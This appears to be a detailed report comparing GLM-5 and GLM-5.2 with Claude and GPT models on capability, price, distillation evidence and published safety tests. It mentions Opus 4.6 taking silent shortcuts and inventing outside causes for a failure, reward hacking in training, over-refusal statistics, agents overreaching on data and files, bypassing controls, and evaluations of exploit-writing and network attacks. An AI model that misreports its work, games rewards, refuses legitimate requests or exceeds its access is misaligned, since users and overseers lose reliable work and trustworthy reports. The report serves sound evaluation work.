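These signs make it very likely that GLM-5.2 was trained on some of Claude's writing, but they can't show how that happened or how much of it was used. By 2026 the web contained a lot of text written by Claude, so a developer who collects web pages for training will pick some up without sending Claude a request. A model could learn to call itself Claude from that alone. Someone could rule out the harness by asking GLM-5.2 who it is many times with no instructions. Showing deliberate, large-scale distillation would require Z.ai's training data or Anthropic's records of who sent requests to Claude.

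If Mowshowitz is right, a distilled model learns mostly from its teacher's answers to common tasks, so it will do well on those and on benchmarks that resemble them, but worse on unusual tasks. This will make it look closer to its teacher than it is. Distillation also works only while the teacher is available. He suspects that developers may keep their strongest models out of reach of anyone who wants to copy them, which would leave companies that depend on distillation further behind.

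Copying alone can't explain GLM-5.2's performance, because it beat Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench, and a model that only imitates another shouldn't outperform it. That result is a little odd, though, since Fable and GPT-5.5 did badly on the same test and Mowshowitz couldn't say why.

A user named Michał Wadas asked GLM-5.2 to add custom error pages to a piece of networking software. Opus 4.8 had failed at the same job the day before and invented outside causes for its failure. GLM-5.2 succeeded in two hours for $7.32, but it had the advantage of first finding Claude's abandoned attempt in the project's history. It wrote that it had been planning the same approach, then looked for the reason that approach had failed.

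One of Mowshowitz's readers added in a reply that if GLM-5.2 learned from Claude, it learned Claude's mistakes as well as its skills, and will tend to be wrong where Claude is wrong. That would make it a poor choice for checking Claude's work, even if it were nearly as capable.

This reply is easy to test. In February, GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 each solved 40 of the 57 tasks on SWE-rebench at least once and failed the other 17 on every attempt. Some overlap in failures would be expected, because some tasks are hard for all models. But if GLM-5 shared many more failures with Opus 4.6 than with an equally strong model from another company, that would suggest the two had learned from the same source.

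Mowshowitz offers none of this evidence for GLM-5 itself. Labonne reported that during the anonymous trial before its release, certain prompts led the model to call itself GLM, and that its style resembled that of earlier GLM models. Z.ai may have distilled Claude for GLM-5 too, but the evidence is much weaker than for GLM-5.2.

### Whether GLM-5 fits the argument

GLM-5's results only partly support Mowshowitz. GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 both lost about five points when the SWE-bench team reran the coding test in a minimal harness, so anyone who treats Z.ai's headline score as a ceiling should treat Anthropic's the same way.

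GLM-5's results on tests that are harder to prepare for are mixed. It did worse on Vals AI's private questions and SWE-rebench's January tasks, as Mowshowitz would expect, but it nearly matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-rebench's February tasks. One of its largest deficits, 23 points, was on CyberGym, a public benchmark that Z.ai could have trained for as easily as any other.

When Z.ai later released GLM-5.1, it also tested several models on KernelBench Level 3, in which a model rewrites code for graphics processors to make it run faster. The Decoder reproduced the company's chart, which tracks each model over about 1,200 tool calls. The task has no set of right answers to memorise, and a model can keep improving its code as long as it finds ways to make it faster.

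| Model | Speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 times |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8 times |
| GLM-5 | 2.6 times |

GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 both made progress early and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 was still improving at the end. GLM-5 finished just 7% below Opus 4.5, which suggests that it hadn't matched that model on benchmarks only because Z.ai had prepared it for them. If it had, it should have fallen well behind on a long, open-ended job like this one. GLM-5 finished 38% below Opus 4.6, a much wider gap than on most of the standard tests.

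Z.ai ran this comparison to advertise GLM-5.1, so it had no reason to flatter GLM-5 and may have picked a task on which the newer model's improvement looked large. Still, the chart is consistent with much of the other evidence. GLM-5 was close to Opus 4.5 on both easy and hard tests, and it tended to fall further behind Opus 4.6 when the work was long and varied, as in office tasks or the simulated business. But Vals AI found that GLM-5 trailed Opus 4.6 by about the same margin on short coding tasks as on longer ones.

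Mowshowitz's advice therefore suits GLM-5 better than his explanation does. A buyer who saw GLM-5 score within three points of Opus 4.6 would have been wise to treat that as the best case. But much of the difference between the models may come from Opus 4.6 being better at long jobs. Short tests would miss that advantage however honestly Z.ai had trained GLM-5.

### How close it came to Opus 4.6

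Most of the other commentators wrote about GLM-5 itself within days of its release. Few had used it for long, and some hadn't used it at all.

The Hacker News commenter mohsen1 was running GLM-5 inside Claude Code on the day it came out, and was happy with it so far but couldn't yet tell whether it was as good as Opus 4.6. This report is useful because many Opus users worked in the same harness, so a large difference would probably have been obvious within hours. A moderate one might take weeks to notice, especially on ordinary work that both models can do.

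Vector Engineering Lab's newsletter *GLM 5 and MiniMax 2.5* placed GLM-5 between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the more expensive Opus 4.5 for real-world coding. It also rated GLM-5 very good at front-end work, which is programming the parts that users see. The emphasis on real-world tasks suggests that someone had used the model, although the newsletter may also have drawn on scores. If GLM-5 was weaker than Opus 4.5, it must have been even further behind Opus 4.6.

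Latent Space (2026) sounded more impressed. Its daily AINews bulletin called GLM-5 "Opus-class" when it summarised Z.ai's announcement, and described the scores as "decent". The bulletin is a digest of other people's posts, and for this issue Latent Space checked 12 subreddits, 544 Twitter accounts and 24 Discord communities. That makes it a good record of what people were saying on release day, but not a test of the model. "Opus-class" is also ambiguous, because Z.ai had compared GLM-5 with Opus 4.5, while readers who had spent the week hearing about Opus 4.6 could easily have thought of that version instead.

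*GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article in *The Batch*, relied on published scores. It praised GLM-5's "outstanding performance among open-weights competitors", which is a safe claim, and reported that the model nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the Intelligence Index. This verdict and Vector Engineering Lab's can both be right, because the index averages ten tests and may not show a difference that matters to programmers. Vector Engineering Lab's verdict is more relevant to readers choosing a model for programming, since it is about programming.

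Commentators disagreed most about how far open models were behind closed ones. In one of the Reddit discussions that Latent Space summarised, commenters said the gap was now only about three months. Teortaxes had just said it was more than a year. Both estimates use the same method, which is to find the oldest leading model that the new model can't beat and count the months since its release. The commenters used the Intelligence Index, where GLM-5 scored about the same as Opus 4.5, a model less than three months old. Teortaxes used WeirdML. Such estimates depend almost entirely on the test, so they mean little unless the test is named.

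In June, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model on WeirdML, but it ranked behind versions of Opus 4.6 and of GPT-5.2, a model older than GLM-5. It also ranked below Opus 4.6 on LiveBench. Since GLM-5.2 is later and stronger than GLM-5, GLM-5 almost certainly trailed Opus 4.6 on both tests too.

Just before GLM-5 appeared, the researcher Nathan Lambert warned about judging models by their scores in *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), a piece in his newsletter about how to compare two American models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, when the margins between them were so fine. If experienced users needed time to tell those two apart, first-day verdicts on GLM-5, good or bad, deserve some scepticism.

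GLM-5 also got less attention than its rivals, so fewer people were looking for its faults and strengths. Last Week in AI, a newsletter and podcast, opened its newsletter issue with Opus 4.6. The podcast hosts spent about 14 minutes on GPT-5.3-Codex and about six on an item covering both GLM-5 and a DeepSeek update, according to Metacast's timestamps for episode *#234*.

### Whether it was worth the money

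Commentators thought GLM-5 was cheap compared with Opus 4.6 but expensive compared with other Chinese models. Labonne noted that it was far cheaper than Opus 4.6, but called it "quite pricey" beside earlier GLM models and similar Chinese ones. He also reported that Z.ai had raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% that week.

The Reddit users whom Latent Space summarised worked out the difference from a cheaper host's prices:

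| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | $0.80 | $2.56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.45 | $2.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | $0.27 | $0.41 |

For a job with a lot of output, GLM-5 cost only slightly more than Kimi K2.5 but about six times as much as the DeepSeek model. Vector Engineering Lab compared it with MiniMax M2.5, another Chinese model released that week, which cost $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output. The lab thought GLM-5 was the better all-round model and MiniMax the "scrappier" one.

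The boldest claim about value came from posters on X, including scaling01, who argued that Chinese companies could deliver about 90% of the capability for a fifth to a tenth of the price. It's unclear what 90% of the capability means, since GLM-5 had 94% of Opus 4.6's score on the Intelligence Index but earned only 55% as much in the simulated vending business. The price claim is easier to check, and it overstates the savings. GLM-5 cost more than a third as much as Opus 4.6 on Vals AI's coding test and about two thirds as much on SWE-rebench.

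GLM-5 was also slow. Using speeds from OpenRouter, Vector Engineering Lab found it the slowest of six models at 21 tokens per second, compared with 31 for Opus 4.6, 46 for GPT-5.2 and 80 for Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-5 needed nearly twice as many output tokens as Opus 4.6 on the Intelligence Index, so at those speeds its output would have taken nearly three times as long to generate. This hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, but a programmer waiting for each answer would soon notice.

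Some of the slowness came from a shortage of computers. Z.ai warned that it couldn't serve everyone, and one Reddit user reported that only subscribers to its most expensive coding plan could use GLM-5 at first, that the middle plan would follow, and that the cheapest would not get it. Customers could get around the shortage by using other hosts, because GLM-5's weights were open and several companies began hosting it within a day. By June, Artificial Analysis measured GLM-5.2 at 95 tokens per second, compared with 58 for Opus 4.8.

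Mowshowitz objected to GLM-5.2's price because other open models could do easy jobs for much less, and for hard jobs people usually want the best model they can get. He thought it made sense mainly for people who had a hard problem and needed an open model. Theo added that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both cheaper and smarter than GLM-5.2 when set to medium reasoning, so comparing it with their most expensive settings was unfair to them. By then Z.ai had also raised its prices to $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, about 40% more than GLM-5.

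In February, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 were cheaper than GLM-5, Opus 4.6 was better, and GPT-5.3-Codex turned out to cost about the same or less per coding task. But companies couldn't build GPT-5.3-Codex into their own software until OpenAI opened API access to it, so until then, those that couldn't afford Opus 4.6 had a stronger reason to choose GLM-5.

### Outside programming

In the best-known trial of GLM-5 on something other than ordinary programming, Simon Willison asked it for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, as he does with each new model. An SVG is a picture written as code that lists shapes with their positions and colours, so a text-only model can produce one. Willison used GLM-5 through OpenRouter and got "a very good pelican on a disappointing bicycle frame". The beak was well defined and the sun and motion lines were nice, but the frame was a wonky red triangle.

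The task is harder than it looks, because GLM-5 has to place every part of the drawing without seeing it. Willison presented the test only as a quick look. He made one request, and the same model might draw a better bicycle on a second attempt. Because the test is now famous, a company could also train a model to draw pelicans.

Labonne criticized what GLM-5 was like to work with, though he described no test of his own. He wrote that early users had mixed general impressions and found its "situational awareness" weaker than Claude's. He concluded that it carried out instructions well but was "perhaps not as thoughtful a collaborator". Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had earlier made the same complaint in almost the same words, in his post comparing GLM-5 to a paperclip maximizer. Labonne doesn't name the early users, and Petersson may well have been one of them, so the two reports should not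 be counted as independent.

A reaction to the American models gives a clearer idea of what such awareness might mean in practice. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in his February review, found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex noticed more about his computer than earlier models had. They looked through his older projects and picked up his preferences and the problems that his usual tools tended to cause. A model that doesn't do this can still write correct code, but its user has to explain these things. If early users found this lacking in GLM-5, that would explain why they were less enthusiastic than its scores suggested.

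Labonne's contrast between a model that carries out orders and one that thinks along with its user is probably too simple, because Opus 4.6 did not always work well with its users either. One user in the same review saw it silently take "a huge shortcut" and wished it would stop to ask questions. Another said it did far too much while trying to fix a known problem and broke other things.

Commentators praised Opus 4.6 for a wider range of work than GLM-5. Ben Schulz called it "a step change" for theoretical physics, saying its derivations were far better than those of Opus 4.5 and that he had found no invented citations. David Dabney, who asks models to identify his blind spots, said it gave him perhaps the most unexpected insight yet. The February comments on GLM-5 are mostly about code, prices and benchmark scores. This may be because Z.ai promoted GLM-5 for engineering and programmers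 were the first to try it, so the narrower focus isn't strong evidence that the model was bad at other things.

Reviews of GLM-5.2 in June were more explicit. The essayist Gwern Branwen asked it for comic ideas and found even the five it picked as the best of twenty "mostly garbage, as usual for GLM outside coding tasks". The words "as usual" make this one of the few June comments that also apply to Z.ai's earlier models. The user iceman found GLM-5.2 only slightly better than GLM-5.1 at role-play and creative writing. QC tried it on media criticism, got a paragraph in which every sentence had the same formulaic construction, and decided that the model was "benchmaxxed". Andy Timm pointed out that weak conversation hurts programmers too, because asking a model to help think through a new feature is a conversation.

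Others liked it for the same things. Raven_Lunatic found that it could keep a coherent personality through a long interview, which only one other open-weight model had managed. Another user enjoyed its role-play and was impressed by its analysis of a fictional character. Some of this is a matter of taste, and none of these people had compared the models blind.

No commentator disputed that GLM-5 was unable to process images. Labonne listed this first among the model's shortcomings and noted that Kimi K2.5, a cheaper open-weight model, could handle them. Reviewers were still complaining in June, because GLM-5.2 couldn't process images either. The limitation is awkward for a model that Z.ai advertised as able to turn source material into finished Word, PDF and Excel files.

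## What was published about GLM-5's safety

Z.ai does not seem to have published a system card for GLM-5. Its technical report, *GLM-5*, describes the model's design, training and test results in detail and includes an "Easter Eggs" section about the Pony Alpha trial. The report does not cover refusals, tests for misuse or dangerous capabilities.

Outsiders provided only a little of this information. The research group EuroSafeAI and one academic paper tested how GLM-5 responds to harmful or questionable requests. Neither tested whether it would help with weapons or hacking, or whether it deceives people. Other academic safety studies from around that time used Z.ai's GLM-4.7 or GLM-5.1 instead.

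### What the technical report covers

In the report, Z.ai mostly uses "alignment" to mean turning a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, whereas in AI safety the word usually means getting a model to pursue the goals that people intend. The last stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model was rewarded for good answers, had three aims. The first, "foundational correctness", meant fewer factual errors, logical errors and ignored instructions. The second, "emotional intelligence", meant answers that sound empathetic and natural. The third was quality on particular tasks, such as writing, role-play and translation.

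The first aim has some bearing on safety, since Z.ai points out that a polished answer with a factual error can mislead the user. It may also help explain GLM-5's low hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's test. But none of the aims concerns when the model should refuse a request, and Z.ai doesn't mention refusals when describing its training conversations. Z.ai says it filtered web pages, books and papers for quality and educational value, but doesn't mention removing harmful material such as instructions for growing dangerous pathogens.

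GLM-5 refuses many requests. Z.ai may have trained it to do so without writing about that training, or the model may have learned to refuse from text that other chatbots generated.

The report's discussion of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn rewards without doing what its trainers wanted, is the closest it comes to alignment research. Z.ai combined three kinds of scoring to make this harder: fixed rules, which are precise but can't capture everything; one kind of scoring model that is consistent but easier to fool with superficial tricks; and another that is harder to fool but less consistent. These precautions are sensible, but Z.ai presents them as ways to make training more effective and does not report how often the finished model still reward hacks.

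CyberGym, which Z.ai lists as a coding benchmark, is the test in the report most clearly relevant to misuse. GLM-5 solved 43.2% of the tasks, up from 23.5% for GLM-4.7, so by this measure the model's ability to find known security flaws nearly doubled. Z.ai notes the improvement but does not discuss how an attacker could use it.

The jump matters less because people could already download Kimi K2.5, which scored 41.3% on CyberGym. GLM-5 scored only about two points higher, so if CyberGym is a fair guide, it gave attackers little they couldn't already get for free. But Z.ai can't take the weights back, so it needed to discover any dangerous ability before release. The lack of published testing is therefore more serious than it would be for a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

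Z.ai's earlier reports did have safety sections. *ChatGLM* (2024), which covers GLM-4, has one called "Safety and Risks". *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that the model scored 89.87 on SafetyBench, between GPT-4.1 at 89.71 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 at 90.48. SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, mental health, privacy and bias.

Z.ai did not report a SafetyBench score for GLM-5. The omission matters little, because SafetyBench mostly tests whether a model can recognise the responsible answer, and a model that can do so may still write something harmful when a user asks for it. However, Z.ai did not report results from a better test in its place.

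### The American system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI published far more. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists tests of the model's safeguards, including some new and more difficult ones, and of user wellbeing, honesty and safety in agentic tasks. The card also has a long assessment of the model's alignment. On 10 February, the day before GLM-5 came out, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and added links to it in the card.

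Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had low rates of misaligned behaviour and was at least as safe overall as any other leading model. Andon Labs found that the model left refunds unpaid and fixed prices in a simulated business, which is consistent with a low rate of such behaviour.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex covers the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. The model was the first release that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model had reached that level but could not rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. Z.ai published no comparable judgement about GLM-5, although its CyberGym score had risen sharply.

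System cards give outsiders specific claims to check, though they don't prove that a model is safe. If a developer reports that its model refuses nearly all requests of a certain kind, anyone with access to the model can send it such requests and count the refusals.

### A promise from 2024

Z.ai published less than it had agreed to. Under its old name, Zhipu AI, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out which severe risks they would test for, how much risk was too much and what they would do if a model reached that point.

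GLM-5 came out a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, reported that Z.ai still had not published a framework. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

| Area | Z.ai | Anthropic | OpenAI |
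|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C− | B− | C |
| Safety frameworks | D− | B− | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | B | C |
| Information sharing | D | B+ | B− |
| Overall | D− | C+ | C |

Z.ai came fifth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and its overall grade fell from the D it received in the previous edition. The experts found it more transparent than other Chinese companies, and it was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. They also credited it with some safety research and some preparation for handling incidents. But they criticised it for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity".

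The F is for risk assessment, which covers the testing that companies did on their current flagship models, including tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. A company can get an F because the experts found hardly any such testing, even if none of its models ever failed a test. The grade isn't specific to GLM-5, because Z.ai had already released GLM-5.1 by June.

Z.ai got its best grade, a C−, for current harms, the area graded partly on how models behave in safety benchmarks. This was just below OpenAI's C and better than Meta's D−. Z.ai's three Fs were in areas that depend on what a company tests, plans or sets up.

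A published framework also gives less assurance if the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to dangerous limits.

### EuroSafeAI's certificate

EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) gives GLM-5 a score of 63 out of 100, or a C, for the first quarter of 2026. EuroSafeAI is a research group based in Zurich, and the certificate is its own rating, not an official approval. The total combines four scores:

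| Score | What it measures | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect for rights such as free expression and privacy | 73 |
| Sociopolitical harm | Resistance to helping with propaganda, disinformation, surveillance and the like | 96 |
| Historical revisionism | Faithfulness to documented history | 0 |
| Anti-authoritarian alignment | Support for democracy over authoritarian rule | 82 |

The four scores average 62.75, which rounds to 63. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), a table of 14 models, confirms that all four count equally, so one zero greatly lowered GLM-5's total.

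The group bases the scores on its members' research papers. For human rights, the researchers looked at how models handle trade-offs involving the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and when the models endorse limits on those rights. For sociopolitical harm, the researchers used the requests in *SocialHarmBench* (2025).

The certificate gives no sample sizes, but a later one for DeepSeek V3.2 suggests how large the harm test was. EuroSafeAI printed that model's harm score as 96.23287671232876, which is 281 out of 292 as a percentage. If each answer either passes or fails, the test must have had at least 292 requests. GLM-5's score of 96 means that it failed about one request in 25.

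That is a good result, but ten of the 14 models scored 96 or more. *SocialHarmBench* includes results for plain requests and for attacks, which try to get round a model's refusals. Scores this high suggest that EuroSafeAI used plain requests. If so, the 96 shows that GLM-5 usually refused harmful requests made openly, but not how it would respond to attacks.

GLM-5 scored 82 for anti-authoritarian alignment. Chinese models had the three highest scores (Qwen3 Coder Next, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5) and also the lowest (DeepSeek V3.2). This isn't a test of censorship, because a model can support democracy in general and still avoid questions about the Chinese government.

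### Why the zero is probably wrong

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) explains the method behind the history score. The researchers built a set of 500 disputed historical events from 45 countries. Each event comes with two reference accounts, one factual and one revisionist, and 11 prompts that ask for different kinds of text, such as a museum label, a social media post or a debate argument. The researchers check which account the model's answer agrees with. The most common failure was sanitisation, in which a model wrote fluent, authoritative text that softened or left out the worst facts.

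Models gave revisionist answers to neutral prompts 10.6% to 31.6% of the time. When explicitly told to write the revisionist version, they did so 80.7% to 96.9% of the time.

If the score is the percentage of answers that aren't revisionist, a zero means that all of GLM-5's answers were revisionist. This is very hard to believe, because even the most compliant model in the paper gave non-revisionist answers about 3% of the time when the researchers told it to be revisionist.

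The other models' scores look odd too. Six of the 14 models scored between 47 and 97, and the other eight, including GLM-5, scored between 0 and 2.24. GPT-5.2 scored 79, while GPT-5-Codex, an older coding model from the same company, scored 2. A technical failure in the test seems much more likely than such a sharp split in how well the models know history.

The later DeepSeek certificate supports this explanation. It gives a D for history and shows "undefined" instead of a score, although the same model had scored 95 in the earlier table. EuroSafeAI's software evidently gives the lowest grade when a result is missing. GLM-5's zero could also be a missing result, though that wouldn't explain the models that scored just under 2. EuroSafeAI calls all its scores preliminary and left the history test out of a later version of the table.

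Removing the history score changes the comparison a great deal:

| Model | Total with history | Average without history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 64 | 84.8 |
| GLM-5 | 63 | 83.7 |

GLM-5 trails Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 25 points in the published totals. Without history, the gap is less than two points and GLM-5 rises from ninth to sixth.

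This table included neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. EuroSafeAI's later version gives Opus 4.6 a total of 79 but no longer lists GLM-5. It also includes GPT-5.3 Chat, which is a different model from GPT-5.3-Codex. The history score is one reason Opus 4.6's 79 can't be fairly compared with GLM-5's 63. Another is that EuroSafeAI probably changed the test or the scoring between the two versions, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's anti-authoritarian score fell from 80 to 68.

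### Helping people break bad rules

*Blind Refusal* (2026) allows a direct comparison between GLM-5 and Opus 4.6. It tests whether models will help a user get round a rule that doesn't deserve to be followed, for instance because it is unjust, absurd, or made by someone who had no right to make it. A control group of requests involves rules that the user has no such reason to evade. The figures are the percentage of requests each model helped with.

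| Reason for breaking the rule | GLM-5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The authority behind it is illegitimate | 38.3 | 53.9 |
| Its content is unjust or absurd | 23.4 | 36.6 |
| The user's case justifies an exception | 25.4 | 29.1 |
| It shouldn't apply in this situation | 24.5 | 25.3 |
| None (control group) | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| All requests | 22.3 | 28.2 |

The control group matters most for safety in the ordinary sense, because a model should usually refuse those requests. GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on it. The models' scores in this group differ by steps of about half a percentage point, which suggests that it contains around 200 requests, so GLM-5 probably helped with just one more than Opus 4.6.

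Opus 4.6 was better than GLM-5 at recognising bad rules. When the authority behind a rule was illegitimate, Opus 4.6 helped the user more than half the time and GLM-5 less than 40% of the time. Both models still refused most requests that had a good reason behind them. Refusing is not always safe in these cases, since it leaves the user stuck with a rule that nobody should have to obey.

GLM-5 wasn't unusually deferential to authority, though. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped with only 6.5% to 9.6% of all requests. At the other extreme, xAI's Grok-4 helped with 54%, but it also helped with a third of the control requests, which involved breaking good rules. GPT-5.3-Codex was not among the models listed.

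These results are reassuring about ordinary requests, but they provide little evidence of how GLM-5 behaves when a user disguises a harmful request, keeps trying after a refusal, or has retrained the downloaded weights.

### Tests of neighbouring versions

Three studies of how safely models behave in agentic tasks included GLM-5.1, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5, and all three found it among the better models.

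*OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested agents with risky "skills", which are third-party add-ons that tell an agent how to do a particular job. Three AI judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all placed GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.6 in the group that behaved less dangerously, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the more dangerous group.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026) tests agents over several rounds of conversation, and GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best scores. Models score well by carrying out harmless changes without producing unsafe ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Both leaders were weaker when the danger lay in bypassing controls or gradually wearing down a user's consent. Every model scored zero in the loss-of-control category.

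*LiveClawBench* (2026) has only 12 safety cases, which require an agent to finish an assistant's job without harmful side effects. GLM-5.1 had the highest score, 59.5 out of 100, followed by GLM-5.2 with 58.6. Kimi K2.7-Code, the most capable model in the study, scored 51.3. Agents often behaved unsafely by doing too much, such as collecting more private information than the job needed or changing files they should have left alone. They were also better at rejecting obvious attacks than at noticing risks hidden in routine work. Lukas Petersson's complaint about GLM-5's aggressive tactics in the simulated business may describe a similar problem, but nobody seems to have run these tests on GLM-5.

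The results for GLM-4.7, the version before GLM-5, are much less favourable. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measures how often attacks get a model to give a dangerous answer in scenarios about catastrophic risks. Attacks on GLM-4.7 succeeded 50% of the time on average across seven kinds of risk. The rate was 80% for scenarios in which AI enables mass harm and 5% for those about a model's goals drifting away from what people want. DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly worse, averaging 56%.

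The studies of GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 measured different things, so they don't show that GLM-5's safety falls somewhere between the two. GLM-5.1 did well at avoiding harm during ordinary work and GLM-4.7 did badly when someone was deliberately trying to get a dangerous answer, but a single model can easily do both.

Results can also change a lot from one version of a model to the next. On *ForesightSafety Bench*, attacks succeeded 52% of the time against a September 2025 version of Kimi K2, but 27% of the time against Kimi K2.5. GLM-4.7 often gave unsafe answers when tested. There is no result for GLM-5, which might have improved as much as Kimi did, or not at all.

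*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers the kind of dangerous-capability testing missing from Z.ai's report, including tests of autonomous cyberattacks, help with fixing failed biology experiments and knowledge of hazardous chemistry. It came out in the same month as GLM-5, but the Z.ai model it lists is GLM-4.7. The American government's CAISI later tested Z.ai's safeguards, but on GLM-5.2.

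## Government and nonprofit tests of the next versions

The AI institutes of the American and British governments both tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, four months after GLM-5. Their tests covered much that evaluations of GLM-5 had not, such as whether the model helps with cyberattacks and how it responds to sensitive biology questions.

GLM-5.2 has much the same design as GLM-5. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, gives its size as 750 billion parameters, compared with 744 billion for GLM-5. But further training can change a model a great deal without changing its design. TechNode (2026) reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credited the improvement to later training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the score on a benchmark of writing cyberattacks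 rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

Capability results for GLM-5.2 are still some evidence about GLM-5, because Z.ai's models kept improving. On tests where GLM-5.2 scored below an American model, GLM-5 almost certainly would have too, and where the two tied, GLM-5 was probably behind. Refusal results don't support similar inferences, because a developer can make a model refuse more or less often from one version to the next.

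### CAISI's capability tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models into a single scale, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with this probability:

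p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This resembles the way Arena turns votes into scores, except that models compete against tasks instead of each other. CAISI uses the same 400-point scale, so if one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it should succeed ten times out of eleven.

On CAISI's scale, GLM-5.2 scored similarly to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. In February, Z.ai had called GLM-5 comparable to GPT-5.2, and Artificial Analysis had placed the two a point apart. If GLM-5.2 was a clear improvement on GLM-5, as reviewers thought in June, GLM-5 would probably have scored below GPT-5.2 on this scale. The scale depends on which tests it includes, so this doesn't prove Z.ai wrong, but it is a reason to read the February claim cautiously.

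These are some of the individual scores, in percent. CAISI turned off the filters around the American models for these tests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
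| ExploitBench (writing attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

The PortBench result is the most interesting because CAISI built the test and keeps it private. The model has to reproduce a command-line tool in a different programming language, and hidden tests check how much of the new version works. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench and by 12 on SWE-bench Verified, and matched it on GPQA Diamond. CAISI also says GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on the private test than even Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding.

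Mowshowitz predicted this pattern for a model whose developer had trained it with famous tests in mind. But porting a whole program also takes longer than fixing one bug, so the result fits equally well with the other explanation, that Z.ai's models fall behind on long tasks. Under either explanation, GLM-5 would almost certainly have trailed Opus 4.6 on PortBench too.

Prompts affected scores even in mathematics. CAISI used an answer format that Z.ai recommends and reports that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

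### Cyberattacks

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. One of its main tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program to running code of its own choosing, so a score of 21.4% is not the share of attacks that took over V8.

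In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with GLM-5's two February rivals, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on 70 self-contained tasks. The easiest were tasks a data analyst might manage, and the hardest needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as both rivals at all four levels of difficulty.

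AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long task. Irregular also found GLM-5.2 strongest on self-contained tasks, which were the easiest of its tests to complete without a long plan.

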